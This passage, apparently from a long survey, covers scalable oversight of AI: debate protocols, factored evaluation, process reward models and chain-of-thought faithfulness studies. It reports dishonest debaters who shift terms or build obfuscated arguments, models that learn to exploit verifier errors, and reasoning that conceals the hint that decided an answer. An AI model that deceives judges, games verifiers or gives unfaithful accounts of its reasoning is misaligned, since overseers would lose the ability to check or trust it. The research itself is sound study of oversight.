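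Factored evaluation avoids having to choose which steps to examine, because judges examine all of them. Barnes and Christiano note that anyone with the resources to check enough steps can have both debaters write out their entire arguments, then check those arguments with a model trained to imitate a human checker. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2024) also avoids recursion, but requires debaters to write out the full argument in a form people can judge. With model judges, checking every step could work for thousands of steps. It can't work for RSA-2048, because splitting the ranges until a judge could check each one would take more steps than any computer could process. If the author stops splitting earlier, the judges have to rate claims that nobody can check, and they will reasonably call each one very likely. Premise 1 then fails even though a bad step exists and some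 judge has examined it.

How often this would happen in practice is uncertain. The team hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws in its physics arguments. Barnes, commenting on Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), which proposes a solution, thought it plausible that the recipe doesn't work for arbitrary claims. Barnes also suggested that the honest debaters may have used the wrong tactics and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence.

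### Cross-examination and fuller rebuttals

Shifting terms have a simpler remedy. In the debates about a melting iceberg, a dishonest debater argued that when the trapped air escapes, the iceberg sinks and displaces more water, so the water spills over. If the honest debater denied that the iceberg displaces more water, the dishonest one could say that "the iceberg" meant only the remaining ice, which does. If the honest debater denied that the water would spill over, the dishonest one could include the air in "the iceberg" again.

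*Cross-examination* lets the critic question a saved copy of the debater from the moment it made a statement. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument the critic will attack, so it can't adapt its definition to the attack. In a toy example adapted from Barnes and colleagues, a debater claims that there are five primes up to 10, because there are three up to 5 and two between 5 and 10. The critic asks whether "between" includes 5:

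- If it does, there are indeed two primes in the range (5 and 7), but the argument counts 5 twice.
- If it doesn't, the argument counts nothing twice, but the only prime in the range is 7.
- If copies give different answers, the critic can show the judge the contradiction. The rules let the critic ask about ten times and choose which answer to present.

Under the rules for people, teams of two imitate this. One partner leaves the room and later answers the question after seeing the debate only up to the disputed statement.

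Isolated judges are especially vulnerable to shifting terms, since the judge of one step never learns how the judge of another understood the same word. An overseer could adapt cross-examination by asking a copy of the author what a word such as "serve" means, without revealing which step is in question, and attaching the answer to every step that uses the word. This wouldn't expose an obfuscated argument, because its author can define every term and answer every question consistently without knowing where the flaw is. In theory, cross-examination greatly enlarges the class of problems that debate can settle, but the proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano concluded that with realistic debaters, a judge can essentially trust only what the debaters have enough computing power to verify.

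When an argument relies on selected evidence, someone has to bring in what the author left out. A critic who may only quote could show the judge one or two of the seven forecasts for Line B, but couldn't explain that there were ten in all and that the author had picked the best three. Ought's untested proposal to let rebuttals state claims would allow that explanation. Barnes and Christiano adopted a similar rule for arguments that mislead even though every statement in them is true. Each round includes an extra question about which answer is better given everything said in that round, and the honest debater can choose to argue about that question instead of a single statement. In factored evaluation, this question would be an additional step, judged by someone who sees the subclaims together with the critic's objection. The critic still has to know about the missing forecasts. If the argument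 is obfuscated, even a critic who can write freely can say only that there is an error somewhere.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, make that vague objection count. One model, the *prover*, answers a yes-or-no question and defends the answer. The other, the *estimator*, never has to point to an error and only gives probabilities. After the estimator has given a probability for the root claim, each round goes as follows:

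1. The prover says whether the estimator's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right.
2. The prover splits the claim into a few subclaims whose answers together settle it.
3. The estimator gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. The scoring compares what these new probabilities imply for the current claim with the estimator's earlier probability. The prover gains if they differ in the direction it named, and loses if they differ in the other direction.
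5. The prover chooses a subclaim for the next round.

In the last round, human judgment takes the place of the new probabilities. Whatever one model gains, the other loses.

Suppose that exactly one of ten subclaims is false and neither model can identify it. The estimator can assign each subclaim a 90% probability while assigning zero probability to all ten being true, so it can still reject the conclusion. If the prover challenges any subclaim's 90% as too low, it has a 90% chance of gaining 0.1 and a 10% chance of losing 0.9, for an average gain of zero. The prover can gain on average only if it has information that the estimator's probabilities don't reflect.

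A dishonest estimator could use the same tactic against a sound argument, spreading its doubts so thinly over ten true subclaims that the prover would gain little by exposing any of them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require the honest prover's argument to be *stable*. A split is *ρ-stable* if, whenever each subclaim gets the wrong answer with a probability of at most *ε*, the claim above it gets the wrong answer with a probability of at most *ρε*, however the errors are related. If all ten subclaims must hold, *ρ* is 10, because ten separate doubts of 10% can add up to 100%. If the claim is that most studies find a drug effective, and two thirds of them do, *ρ* is only 4, whether there are thirty studies or three thousand, because someone would have to overturn a quarter of the favourable studies to change the answer.

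Their main theorem has two parts. Let *d* be the number of rounds in which the prover splits a claim:

- **Honest prover.** If the prover can correctly answer every subclaim and its splits are *ρ*-stable, its expected reward is at least 1/*ρ*ᵈ⁺¹, whatever the estimator does.
- **Any prover.** For every prover, there is an estimator that limits the prover's average reward to *c*/*ρ*ᵈ⁺¹ + *η*. Here *c* is the share of questions that the prover answers correctly, and *η* is a margin that the estimator can shrink by using more computation. This holds even if the splits are unstable.

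If *η* is small enough, a prover that answers 80% of questions correctly can therefore earn only about 80% of what an honest one would. A second theorem covers the case where the prover commits to a strategy first and the estimator responds as well as it can. The best strategies then answer nearly all questions correctly, if stable arguments exist for nearly all of them.

The first version of the main theorem was wrong, because of a mistake in how it defined stability. Three researchers found and fixed the error, and joined as co-authors of the July 2026 revision. Even in its corrected form, the theorem promises less than an overseer might hope:

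- It is about averages over many questions. An official with a single argument about trams gets no guarantee that the verdict on it is right.
- The estimator wins against a true claim if the prover has no stable argument for it. Stability is a condition for accepting sound arguments, and the protection against false ones doesn't depend on it.
- The difference in reward can be tiny. With *ρ* = 4 and five rounds of splitting, the honest prover's guaranteed reward is about 0.0002, when a single error in the last round can be worth as much as 1.
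- The computation that the proof allows the estimator grows eightfold with each additional subclaim in a split, so the prover can use only a few at a time.
- The proof shows that a good estimator exists, using a procedure that nobody can actually run because it needs the true answers. Training has to find one some other way.

Irving adds that the estimator must have the prover's knowledge. A much stronger prover may be able to steer the argument in ways the estimator can't defend against.

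Barnes admired the technical work but, in reply to Brown-Cohen and Irving, said that the protocol doesn't solve the original examples. An overseer could always stay safe by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated, and the difficulty was accepting the sound ones. Barnes also objected that the definition of stability excluded arguments that need every step to hold, such as proofs. The corrected definition doesn't strictly exclude them, but *ρ* is then as large as the number of subclaims, and the training signal is about as weak as if a critic had picked subclaims at random. Many of the arguments people would want to check with factored evaluation need every step to hold. The protocol is much better suited to conclusions supported by many independent pieces of evidence.

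In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to use the protocol to train Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on questions about long passages, with larger models in place of the human judge. The smallest estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and its prover barely changed during training. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator's probabilities stayed near 50%. Guan and Hou attribute these results to a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and the way such models learn. But their models were small, their trees were shallow, and they had no test with hidden flaws. The experiment therefore shows that the protocol is hard to train at this scale, but it did not test whether the protocol would resist obfuscated arguments.

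### Biases in debate judges

Prover-estimator debate also assumes that the person in the last round judges correctly. A reader asked Brown-Cohen and Irving what would happen if people were systematically biased, for instance by finding cheerful claims more probable. Irving replied that this could break the scheme and was a big issue.

In October 2026 Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested how easily rhetoric sways human judges. They had language models debate four detective stories, with one side accusing the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. Each side made an opening speech, an argument and a rebuttal. The researchers then rewrote one side's later speeches to exploit one of four weaknesses:

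- *anchoring*, by building the case around facts from the opening speeches
- *verbosity*, by using more words and detail than the point needs
- *fallacy oversight*, by relying on a fallacy such as a false dilemma
- *pro-jargon bias*, by using technical or legal-sounding terms.

This gave 68 debates, 64 with a manipulated side and four without. The researchers recruited 400 people online. Each person read one debate without seeing the original story and picked the culprit, with a small bonus for being right. After excluding people who read implausibly fast or failed a question about the story, the researchers had 369 judges.

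The manipulations moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2. The estimates for the four types ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant by itself, so the study can't show which ones work. The 8.6-point figure also doesn't estimate the effect of such rhetoric in general, because the researchers kept a manipulated debate only if it had swayed at least one of six language-model judges in the intended direction and none in the other.

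Judges' accuracy was poor regardless of the manipulations, at about 52% overall, where guessing would give 50%. They were right 63% of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41% when the accuser spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute this gap to speaking order, but it may partly reflect which stories were harder, because the culprit's accuser always spoke first in two of the stories and always second in the other two. Among the 242 people whose written explanations the researchers analysed, accuracy ranged from 29% for one story to 72% for another.

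Judges reported biased arguments in 55% of the manipulated debates and 49% of the others, so they could hardly tell the two apart. The 88 judges who correctly named the manipulated side chose it less often than the other judges did (48% against 63%), but they were no better at identifying the culprit. The most confident judges were right less than half the time, which is discouraging for any method that relies on judges' stated credences.

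More careful judges might have done better. Barnes and Christiano found online workers inattentive or poor at critical reasoning, and began to accept only people who answered all five questions on a reasoning test correctly. The detective judges took no such test, and could reach a verdict after little more than a minute of reading. They also couldn't check the story for what the debaters had left out.

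These judges read whole debates, so any conclusion about judges who see only one step is an inference. Showing judges a single step should weaken some of the manipulations. A length limit on each step leaves little room for verbosity, and a judge who hasn't read any opening speeches can't anchor on them. But jargon and fallacies fit easily into a single step, and a judge who can't see the rest of the argument has fewer ways to discover that an impressive term means nothing. An author who knows which step is weak could save the most persuasive wording for that step, since the others don't need it under the weakest-link rule. Researchers could test these predictions by cutting the detective debates into steps and giving the plain and manipulated versions of each step to different judges.

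## Using step judgments to train models

Developers can also use judgments of parts of an answer to train the model that writes the answers. People can't judge every new answer during training, so developers usually train a *verifier*, a model that predicts how a judge would rate each part, and use its scores as the training signal. Many papers call a verifier of steps a *process reward model*. A mistake that the verifier has learned can affect everything the model writes afterwards, whereas a judge's mistake about Line A affects only one decision.

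### Summaries of books the labellers hadn't read

OpenAI ran an early large test of this idea. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3, then the company's main language model, to summarise whole novels. A labeller needed more than 12 hours to read a book and another hour to summarise it, over 50 times as long as one piece of the divided task took.

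A program cut each book into passages of about 600 tokens (words or parts of words), which gave roughly 200 passages for an average book. The model summarised each passage, then summarised those summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and so on until one summary was left. The labellers compared two summaries of the same text and chose the better one. They saw only the text being summarised (a passage or a set of lower-level summaries) and summaries of what came before. They were to ignore any errors about the book in the lower-level summaries and judge only whether the new summary matched its input, which is very close to judging step validity. A second model learned to predict the labellers' choices, and its predictions served as the reward.

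For the final test, two labellers read each of 40 popular books from 2020 in full. They gave over 5% of the best model's summaries a 6 out of 7 and over 15% a 5. Human-written summaries sometimes received the same scores, but the model's were still much worse on average. Summaries of whole books also scored well below summaries of the pieces, because errors from every level carried into the final text.

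Some errors came from missing context. The model reported a marriage proposal in *Pride and Prejudice* because it saw only a passage in which someone asks for the heroine's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that the request was for a dance. Labellers also agreed with each other less when the summaries they worked from were incoherent, so the training signal got worse towards the top of the tree. Training on all levels did no better than training on the first group of passages and their joint summary, and the team couldn't fully explain why.

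Wu and colleagues wanted labellers to consult the original text when the summaries were confusing, but GPT-3 could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time. Current models can read a whole novel at once, so they no longer need it divided into parts, but people who haven't read the novel still need the division.

### Step labels for mathematics

OpenAI's next influential study, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), collected labels for reasoning instead of summaries. A version of GPT-4 wrote solutions to competition problems from the MATH dataset. Labellers saw the problem, the solution's steps in order and the correct final answer, but no reference solution, so that they wouldn't favour one route. They marked a step positive if it was correct and made progress, neutral if it was acceptable but made no progress, and negative otherwise. They stopped at the first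 negative step.

These labellers had read all the earlier steps, so this isn't strictly factored evaluation, and we can't tell from the study whether isolated judges would have given the same labels. Before starting, each labeller had to match the researchers' labels on at least 75% of the test questions.

The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. The team mostly chose solutions that the current verifier scored highly but that reached a wrong answer, since the verifier must have scored at least one step wrongly in each. In a smaller simulation, choosing solutions this way made each label about 2.6 times as useful for training.

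To test the verifier, the researchers had the model write 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems. The verifier's top-ranked solution was right for 78.2% of the problems, a better result than taking the most common answer or using a verifier trained only on whether final answers were right. On 234 questions from recent science exams and mathematics contests, the verifier scored 72.9%, compared with 61.3% for the most common answer and 63.8% for the verifier trained on final answers.

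The two verifiers had learned from different solutions, so that comparison was uneven. Lightman and colleagues therefore used their large verifier in place of human labellers and trained small verifiers on identical solutions. The verifiers trained on step labels again performed better. An earlier study by Uesato and colleagues had found no difference in final accuracy on grade-school problems. Lightman and colleagues attribute this mainly to the earlier study's smaller number of step labels.

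The advantage hasn't carried over to every newer model. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier on PRM800K and used it to choose among eight solutions by Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a later model. Averaged over seven benchmarks, the verifier's choices were right 64.9% of the time, slightly less often than the most common answer (66.2%).

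### How labels become a score and a reward

A verifier reads a solution up to the end of a step and outputs a number *r* between 0 and 1, its estimate that the step is good. Training adjusts the verifier to reduce the loss

loss = −[*y* log *r* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *r*)],

where *y* is 1 if the label says the step is good and 0 if it doesn't. If the label is 1, an output of 0.9 costs about 0.1 and an output of 0.1 costs about 2.3.

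The formula also shows how disagreement among labellers affects the verifier. Suppose 70% of them would accept a certain kind of step. If the verifier is trained on their individual votes, the loss is lowest at *r* = 0.7. If it is trained on the majority verdict instead, it learns to output nearly 1, which no longer reflects the disagreement.

To rank whole solutions, developers have to combine the step scores. Lightman and colleagues multiply them, so a solution with five of these disputed steps scores 0.7⁵, or 0.17, even if all five are sound. A model trained on such scores learns to prefer steps that labellers find uncontroversial.

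A verifier can be used to reward each step or to choose which solutions a model should learn to prefer. In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) gave a reward at the end of every step. This raised the accuracy of Mistral-7B, a small model, from 77.9% to 84.1% on the GSM8K word problems and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. Rewards based on a verifier of whole solutions raised it to 81.8% and 31.3%. In *Unveiling Chain of Step Reasoning for Vision-Language Models with Fine-grained Rewards*, Chen, Lou and colleagues (2025) trained models that reason about images. They sampled 16 solutions per question, used a verifier to pair better solutions with worse ones, and trained the model to prefer the better ones. Three rounds raised one model's average on six benchmarks from 71.0% to 73.4%.

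### People, model judges and continuations

Human step labels are expensive, so researchers often ask a language model to judge each step instead. Wang and colleagues label a step without judging the step itself, by having a model finish the solution from that point several times and counting how many of these *continuations* reach the known right answer. The *hard label* is 1 if any continuation succeeds and 0 if none does. The *soft label* is the share that succeed, so three successes in eight give a hard label of 1 and a soft label of 0.375.

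This measures whether a step is useful to the model that finishes the solution, and a useful step need not be valid. Suppose the problem is to simplify 16/64, and a solution begins "Cancel the 6 on the top and the 6 on the bottom". This invalid step leaves 1/4, which happens to be right, so every continuation succeeds and the step gets a perfect label. Or suppose the problem is to add the whole numbers from 1 to 100, and a solution begins "Add them one at a time: 1 + 2 = 3". The step is valid, but a weak model may make a mistake in the next 98 additions in all eight attempts, and the step then gets a label of 0.

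Wang and colleagues defined a good step as one with the potential to reach the right answer, so for their purposes this isn't a flaw. On 160 steps from GSM8K, their hard labels matched human ones 86% of the time with four continuations per step, but more continuations made the labels less accurate. If each continuation from a bad step has a 10% chance of recovering, the step will get a good hard label 34% of the time with four continuations and 57% with eight.

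Zhang and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on labels from each source. They tested how well the resulting verifiers chose among eight solutions, and how well they found errors in ProcessBench, a set of solutions in which people have marked the first wrong step. The error-finding score combines accuracy on flawed solutions, where the verifier has to name the right step, with accuracy on sound ones:

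| Source of labels | Training examples | Chosen solution has the right answer | Error-finding score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Model judge | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The human labels were by far the best for finding errors, although there were fewer of them and they covered only MATH problems. They also came from different solutions, so the fairest comparison is between the first two rows, which used the same solutions.

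The order is reversed when the verifiers choose solutions, though the differences are small. That test checks only the final answer, and models often reach right answers through wrong steps. A verifier that correctly rejects such a solution may lose points. In ProcessBench's examples of right answers with wrong steps, every earlier openly available verifier that Zhang and colleagues tested caught fewer than half of the errors on average. Several of these verifiers gave their lowest score to the final step in more than 40% of solutions, which suggests they had learned mainly to check answers.

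Zhang and colleagues found that it helped to keep an example only if the continuations and the model judge agreed on where the first error was. About 40% of the examples remained, and a verifier trained on them found errors about as well as one trained on all of the judge's labels. *SCAN* (2025) describes the noise in continuation labels as considerable and also tries to remove it.

Labels from judges don't measure only validity either. *VersaPRM* (2025) instructs a judge to mark a step as bad if checking it would take extensive effort, even if the step is correct. In Chen and colleagues' data, a step that the model judge rated "neutral" counts as correct if the solution's final answer is right and as incorrect otherwise, so the same minor gap can get either label.

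Continuations also require a known answer. For an argument about tram passengers, the answer won't be known until the line has run for a few years, but people and model judges can label the argument today.

### Steps after the first error

Steps after a solution's first mistake may still be sound, as step 2 was in the earlier example about eggs. Lightman and colleagues had their labellers stop at the first error, to save labour and to keep the comparison with final-answer labels simple, so the labellers would never have reached step 2. Zhang and colleagues remove everything after the first error from their training data. *AutoPRM* (2024) marks all later steps as incorrect, which would mislabel step 2.

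Removing the steps after the first error avoids false labels, but the training data then contains no sound inferences from wrong premises. Step 3 of the example was such an inference, and a judge in factored evaluation should accept it. Because the verifier hasn't been trained on such steps, its scores on ordinary benchmarks are a poor predictor of how well it would work as an isolated judge.

### Verifiers that are too lenient or too strict

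Verifiers, like judges, differ in how strict they are. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (May 2026) studies general language models that write a review of each step before giving a verdict. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) call a verifier *under-critical* if it accepts a solution that contains an error and *over-critical* if it rejects a sound one.

One under-critical review accepted a step that simplified (*x* − 16 + 100) − 25 to *x* + 44, when the result should be *x* + 59. The review had copied the solution's arithmetic without redoing it. On *Hard2Verify*'s competition problems, Qwen3-8B accepted 94% of the fully sound solutions but correctly located the first error in only 13% of the flawed ones. With a prompt asking for more criticism, it located the first error in 18% of flawed solutions but accepted only 79% of sound ones. A majority vote over eight runs with that prompt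 brought acceptance of sound solutions back to 92% but raised the share of first errors located only to 19%.

Zhou and colleagues suspected that the model's verdict was partly formed before it wrote the review. They compared its internal activity just before reviews that wrongly accepted a step with its activity just before reviews that rightly rejected one, then added the average difference to the model's activity at every paragraph break. At the best setting, this reduced under-critical mistakes by a third on one set of problems. The opposite adjustment reduced over-critical mistakes by 57%. Each adjustment made the other kind of mistake more common when it was applied in every case. A selective version raised the scores of a verifier already trained for the job from 76% to 81% on sound solutions and from 29% to 37% on flawed ones.

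The researchers didn't train a model against these verifiers, but a small calculation shows why leniency matters most on hard problems. Suppose a model solves a problem in 1% of its attempts, and in another 3% it writes a wrong solution that the verifier accepts. If the verifier also accepts all the right solutions, three quarters of the rewarded solutions will be wrong. If the model solves an easier problem in 40% of its attempts, and the verifier still accepts wrong solutions in another 3%, only about 7% of the rewarded solutions will be wrong. If an over-critical verifier rejects unfamiliar but sound methods, the model will learn to avoid them.

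### Experts who can only rule out answers

All of these methods need a judge who can assess the step. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, consider questions that no single expert can answer. A cardiologist may not know what is wrong with a patient but can still rule out heart disease.

Their method requires multiple-choice questions with *K* options and one expert for each option. For every question, the researchers pick one of the experts at random and ask whether that expert's option is the answer. A yes reveals the right answer, while a no rules out one option. Let *q* be the share of questions with a no on which the AI system avoided the ruled-out option. An unbiased estimate of the system's accuracy is

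accuracy = (*K* − 1)*q* − (*K* − 2).

For example, suppose there are four possible diagnoses and 300 questions with a no, and the system chose the ruled-out diagnosis on 30 of them. Then *q* is 0.9, and the estimated accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 0.7. Only wrong answers can match the ruled-out diagnosis, and they do so one time in three, so 30 matches suggest about 90 wrong answers out of 300.

Ruling out an option gives less information than naming the right one. An equally precise estimate therefore needs 1 + (*K* − 2)/*A* times as many labels, where *A* is the system's accuracy. That is just under four times as many in this example, but 71 times for a system that is right 20% of the time on questions with 16 options. The expert must also be chosen at random. If a hospital sent every patient with chest pain to the cardiologist, the ruled-out diagnoses would tend to be the tempting ones, and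 the system would look worse than it is.

On a set of medical abstracts, the estimate was 68.8%, compared with 70.4% from ordinary labels. Yin and colleagues also used such scores to guide an automatic search for better arrangements of AI agents, and the arrangements it found beat hand-designed ones on three benchmarks. They reported the better of two ways of calculating the score, which somewhat overstates the method's performance. They also generated the experts' replies from answer keys, so the experts never made mistakes.

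Like factored evaluation, the method spreads supervision among people who each know a small part of the problem, but it divides up the possible answers instead of the argument. It estimates how often a system is right on average, so the official with one argument about trams would learn how far to trust the system in general but not which step to doubt.

### Writing for the judge

A model rewarded for steps that judges approve of may learn to write steps that only look good. Wu and colleagues saw a harmless case of this when, at one point in training, their model strongly favoured summaries that began by saying a character "reflects". The researchers started each new round of reinforcement learning from a model trained only to imitate human summaries, and penalised the new model for drifting too far from it.

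More serious cases would involve unsound reasoning that passes the check. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a model trained directly on a verifier's scores can exploit the verifier's systematic errors without reasoning any better, and cites 2025 work by Agrawal and colleagues and by Baker and colleagues. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) similarly objects that step verifiers bring back a learned judge that models can game, which automatic checks of final answers had removed.

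After Wang and colleagues used their verifier to train a model, choosing the model's solutions with the verifier became less accurate than taking the most common answer. Before training, the verifier's choices were right on 37.3% of MATH problems and the most common answer on 35.1%. After training, the figures were 41.1% and 42.3%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the verifier was no longer good enough for the improved model. The verifier could also have lost its advantage because the model learned to produce errors that it misses, but the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

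Lightman and colleagues argue that rewarding steps is still safer than rewarding results, because it directly encourages reasoning that people endorse, while rewarding results can teach a model to reach the right answer by bad reasoning or to exploit the way results are measured. The argument is reasonable, but they couldn't test it in their study because they used the verifier only to choose among solutions, not to train the model that wrote them.

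Another reply is to replace learned judgments with exact checks wherever possible. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* has software check each operation in a program against its declared input and output types. That works for programs, but much reasoning has no such checks. *PRO-Step* (2026) trains a verifier for systems that look up documents as they reason, where each step must be logically sound and supported by the retrieved text. *BioPRM* (2026) extends step verification to laboratory protocols in biology. Some newer verifiers, including those in *PRO-Step* and *StepWiser* (2025), write out their reasons before giving a verdict, which gives an overseer something to inspect, though Zhou and colleagues' examples show that these reasons can be superficial too.

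Developers can use factored evaluation to test whether a model has learned to exploit the verifier's errors. They could reserve some human judges whose ratings are never used in training, and have them rate isolated steps from the model before and after training. If the verifier's scores rise and the reserved judges' ratings don't, the model has probably learned to exploit those errors. If both rise, the reserved judges should also rate arguments with known errors, because a model can learn to exploit weaknesses that these judges share with the people who labelled the training data.

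## What step-by-step checking can show about a model's chain of thought

Premise 5 of the case for factored evaluation is that the steps an AI system writes are the reasoning that matters. This is easier to accept for a finished argument, whose author chose every step to support the conclusion, than for a chain of thought, which is more like rough notes. It can include guesses, backtracking and abandoned methods, and nobody edits it for a reader.

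In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) asked nine experienced users of reasoning models to find the errors in a model's chain of thought. Several called it too long, and four couldn't trace its premises to its conclusions because the model kept correcting itself and branching off. The researchers later split 13 chains into 2,030 sentences and found that only 1,171 contained a claim that a judge could check. The other 42% were remarks such as "This seems reasonable".

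A model doesn't write its chain of thought to persuade anyone, so the chain of thought may still mention evidence that a finished argument can leave out, such as the forecasts that favour Line B when the author wants Line A. Training on judges' approval could change that.

### Validity, support and faithfulness

Someone auditing a chain of thought might want to know any of these things:

- **Validity:** does each step follow from its premises?
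- **Support:** do the steps together justify the answer?
- **Faithfulness:** did the steps produce the answer?

A chain can pass on validity and support and still fail on faithfulness. Suppose the official asks an AI system which tram line will carry more passengers, and mentions that the mayor is hoping for Line A. The model writes:

1. About 41,000 people live near Line A's stops and 26,000 near Line B's.
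2. Trams will run every six minutes on both lines.
3. The planners expect residents along the two lines to make about the same number of tram trips each.
4. So Line A will probably carry more passengers.

Judges use the planning documents to confirm the first three steps and agree that the last one follows from them. The official then deletes the remark about the mayor and asks the model again twenty times. The model now usually writes about the university on Line B, whose students live elsewhere, and recommends Line B. The remark about the mayor had changed the model's recommendation, but the original chain never mentioned it.

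Faithfulness matters even to an official who only wants a passenger forecast, because a model that leans towards Line A from the start will tend to write down the evidence for Line A and omit the university. An unfaithful chain of thought is therefore a good reason to look for missing evidence.

### How important a step looks and how important it is

To test faithfulness, researchers need to measure how much each step affects the answer. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, do this by rerunning the model from the middle of its own chain. They cut the chain off just before a step, let the model continue 50 times, and count how often it reaches the answer it originally gave. They then do the same from just after the step. The step's *advantage* is the difference:

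advantage = (share reaching the original answer after the step) − (share reaching it before the step)

This resembles the continuation labels that developers use to train verifiers, but it uses many more reruns, and its target is the model's own answer rather than the correct one. Du and colleagues call a step *consequential* if its advantage very probably exceeds 10 percentage points in either direction.

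The text of a chain of thought can mislead, as two steps from a solution to a geometry problem show. In one, the model writes that it may have made an error in the problem setup and decides to check again. In the other, it suggests that the error may be in the coordinates of point A. Both look like ordinary self-checking, but the first had no effect on the model's chance of reaching its final answer. The second, which uncovered a wrong sign, raised that chance from about 52% to 94%.

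Du and colleagues then tested whether other language models could find the consequential steps by reading the solutions. The solutions came from Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, and fewer than one step in forty was consequential. Judges without special training did better than chance but still very poorly. On problems from the main datasets, the best of them scored about a ninth of the highest score that measurement noise allowed.

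Models trained specifically for the task did better, but mainly on solutions with wrong answers. The table takes the 0.5% of steps that the stronger trained models ranked as most important and shows how many really were consequential. The figures in brackets are cautious estimates of the best score that the noisy measurements allow:

| | Final answer wrong | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|
| New problems from the datasets used in training | 55–60% (61–62%) | 8–16% (72%) |
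| Problems from another dataset | 55–72% (61–62%) | 18–29% (56%) |

Part of this gap may arise because the consequential step in solutions with wrong answers was often the one that stated the answer, which is easy to spot. In solutions with right answers, it was more often a step that expressed doubt or checked earlier work, and these solutions contain many such steps that change nothing. The judges in this study were all models and the problems were all mathematical, so people reading other kinds of text might do better or worse.

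A low advantage doesn't prove that a step contributed nothing to the answer. If a model can reliably evaluate a logical expression, it will reach the right answer from any point in its chain, so every step has an advantage of about zero. But the model may need to work out each part of the expression to get there. To show that something outside the chain produced the answer, researchers have to change that thing and see whether the answer changes.

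Du and colleagues did this with 100 stories whose narrators had behaved badly, according to most people who judged them. They asked a model whether the narrator was in the wrong, with and without a hint that favoured the narrator. The model sided with the narrator in 37% of cases without the hint and 95% with it. The share of chains with at least one consequential step fell from 58% without the hint to 15% with it. The hint had mostly fixed the answer before the model wrote anything, as the mayor's remark did in the tram example. The test doesn't show how many of these chains would have passed a check of their individual steps.

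### Answers that come before the reasoning

Another way to study faithfulness is to interrupt the model's reasoning and make it answer. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this after every sentence of each chain. They also recorded the answer the model gave with no reasoning. Averaged over four kinds of task, their main model, Qwen3-4B, changed its answer during the chain in only 32% of cases. After the last change, it wrote another 760 tokens on average.

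The average hides very large differences between tasks. This table shows how often the answer never changed, ignoring brief flips that didn't last:

| Task | Qwen3-4B | GPT-OSS-20B (high effort) |
|---|---|---|
| Choose one of several software tools | 99% | 96% |
| Answer a multiple-choice question | 67% | 64% |
| Write a search query | 63% | 97% |
| Solve a problem with a numerical answer | 24% | 15% |

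The models usually changed their answer while working through numerical problems, so the written work probably mattered there. They almost never changed their choice of tool, so a judge who checks a chain of thought about which tool to use is mostly checking a justification for a choice the model would have made anyway. The justification can still be sound, just as someone who remembers that 7 × 8 is 56 can write out a correct proof of it.

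Datta and colleagues also used harder tests, including *Humanity's Last Exam*, a collection of expert-level questions. The models changed their answers more often on these tests, but still wrote between 32% and 67% of their reasoning tokens after the final change. None of the models in the main comparison had more than about 30 billion parameters, so the figures may not hold for the leading systems.

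The reruns by Du and colleagues are more encouraging. With its reasoning mode on, their small model was already likely to reach the right answer from the first step in 61% of its solutions. When it ended with a wrong answer, that answer was likely from the start only 12% of the time. The test let the model keep reasoning, so a high chance at the start can mean that the model works the answer out reliably, not that it has already settled on it. Wrong answers mostly formed during the chain, where an overseer would look for mistakes.

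The written text can also change an answer directly. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted hints into the reasoning of three models, including DeepSeek-R1, and collected 45,000 responses to 50 questions with and without the hints. The hints changed the models' answers, but the models didn't acknowledge their influence. Together, these experiments suggest that whether a chain produced an answer depends on the model, the task and the prompt, and that nobody can tell by reading a single chain.

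### What human readers can pick out

One study suggests that people are quite good at spotting the steps that matter. *GPO* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents a training method that finds the critical step in a chain of thought, meaning the one with the highest advantage, and then trains the model from that point. To see whether people agreed with the method, the researchers showed 50 college students five problems, each with a model's chain of thought. For each problem, the students chose between the step the method had marked as critical and three others picked at random. TheSHARE of students who chose the marked step was 44%, 68%, 88%, 76% and 56% on the five problems, where guessing would give 25%.

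Picking the critical step from four options is much easier than finding it in a whole chain. The randomly chosen steps are often trivial, such as restating the question. A student who can rule out two trivial steps and guesses between the remaining two will be right half the time without knowing what made the model change course. In a real audit, the reader faces dozens or hundreds of steps, many of which look important.

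There were also only five problems, and the method's choices may be unreliable. In training, it estimated each step's value from four reruns, so one lucky rerun could shift the estimate by 25 percentage points. Yu and colleagues say the students recognised pivotal moments in reasoning *failures*. If most of the chains failed, the result fits the finding that consequential steps are easier to recognise when the answer is wrong.

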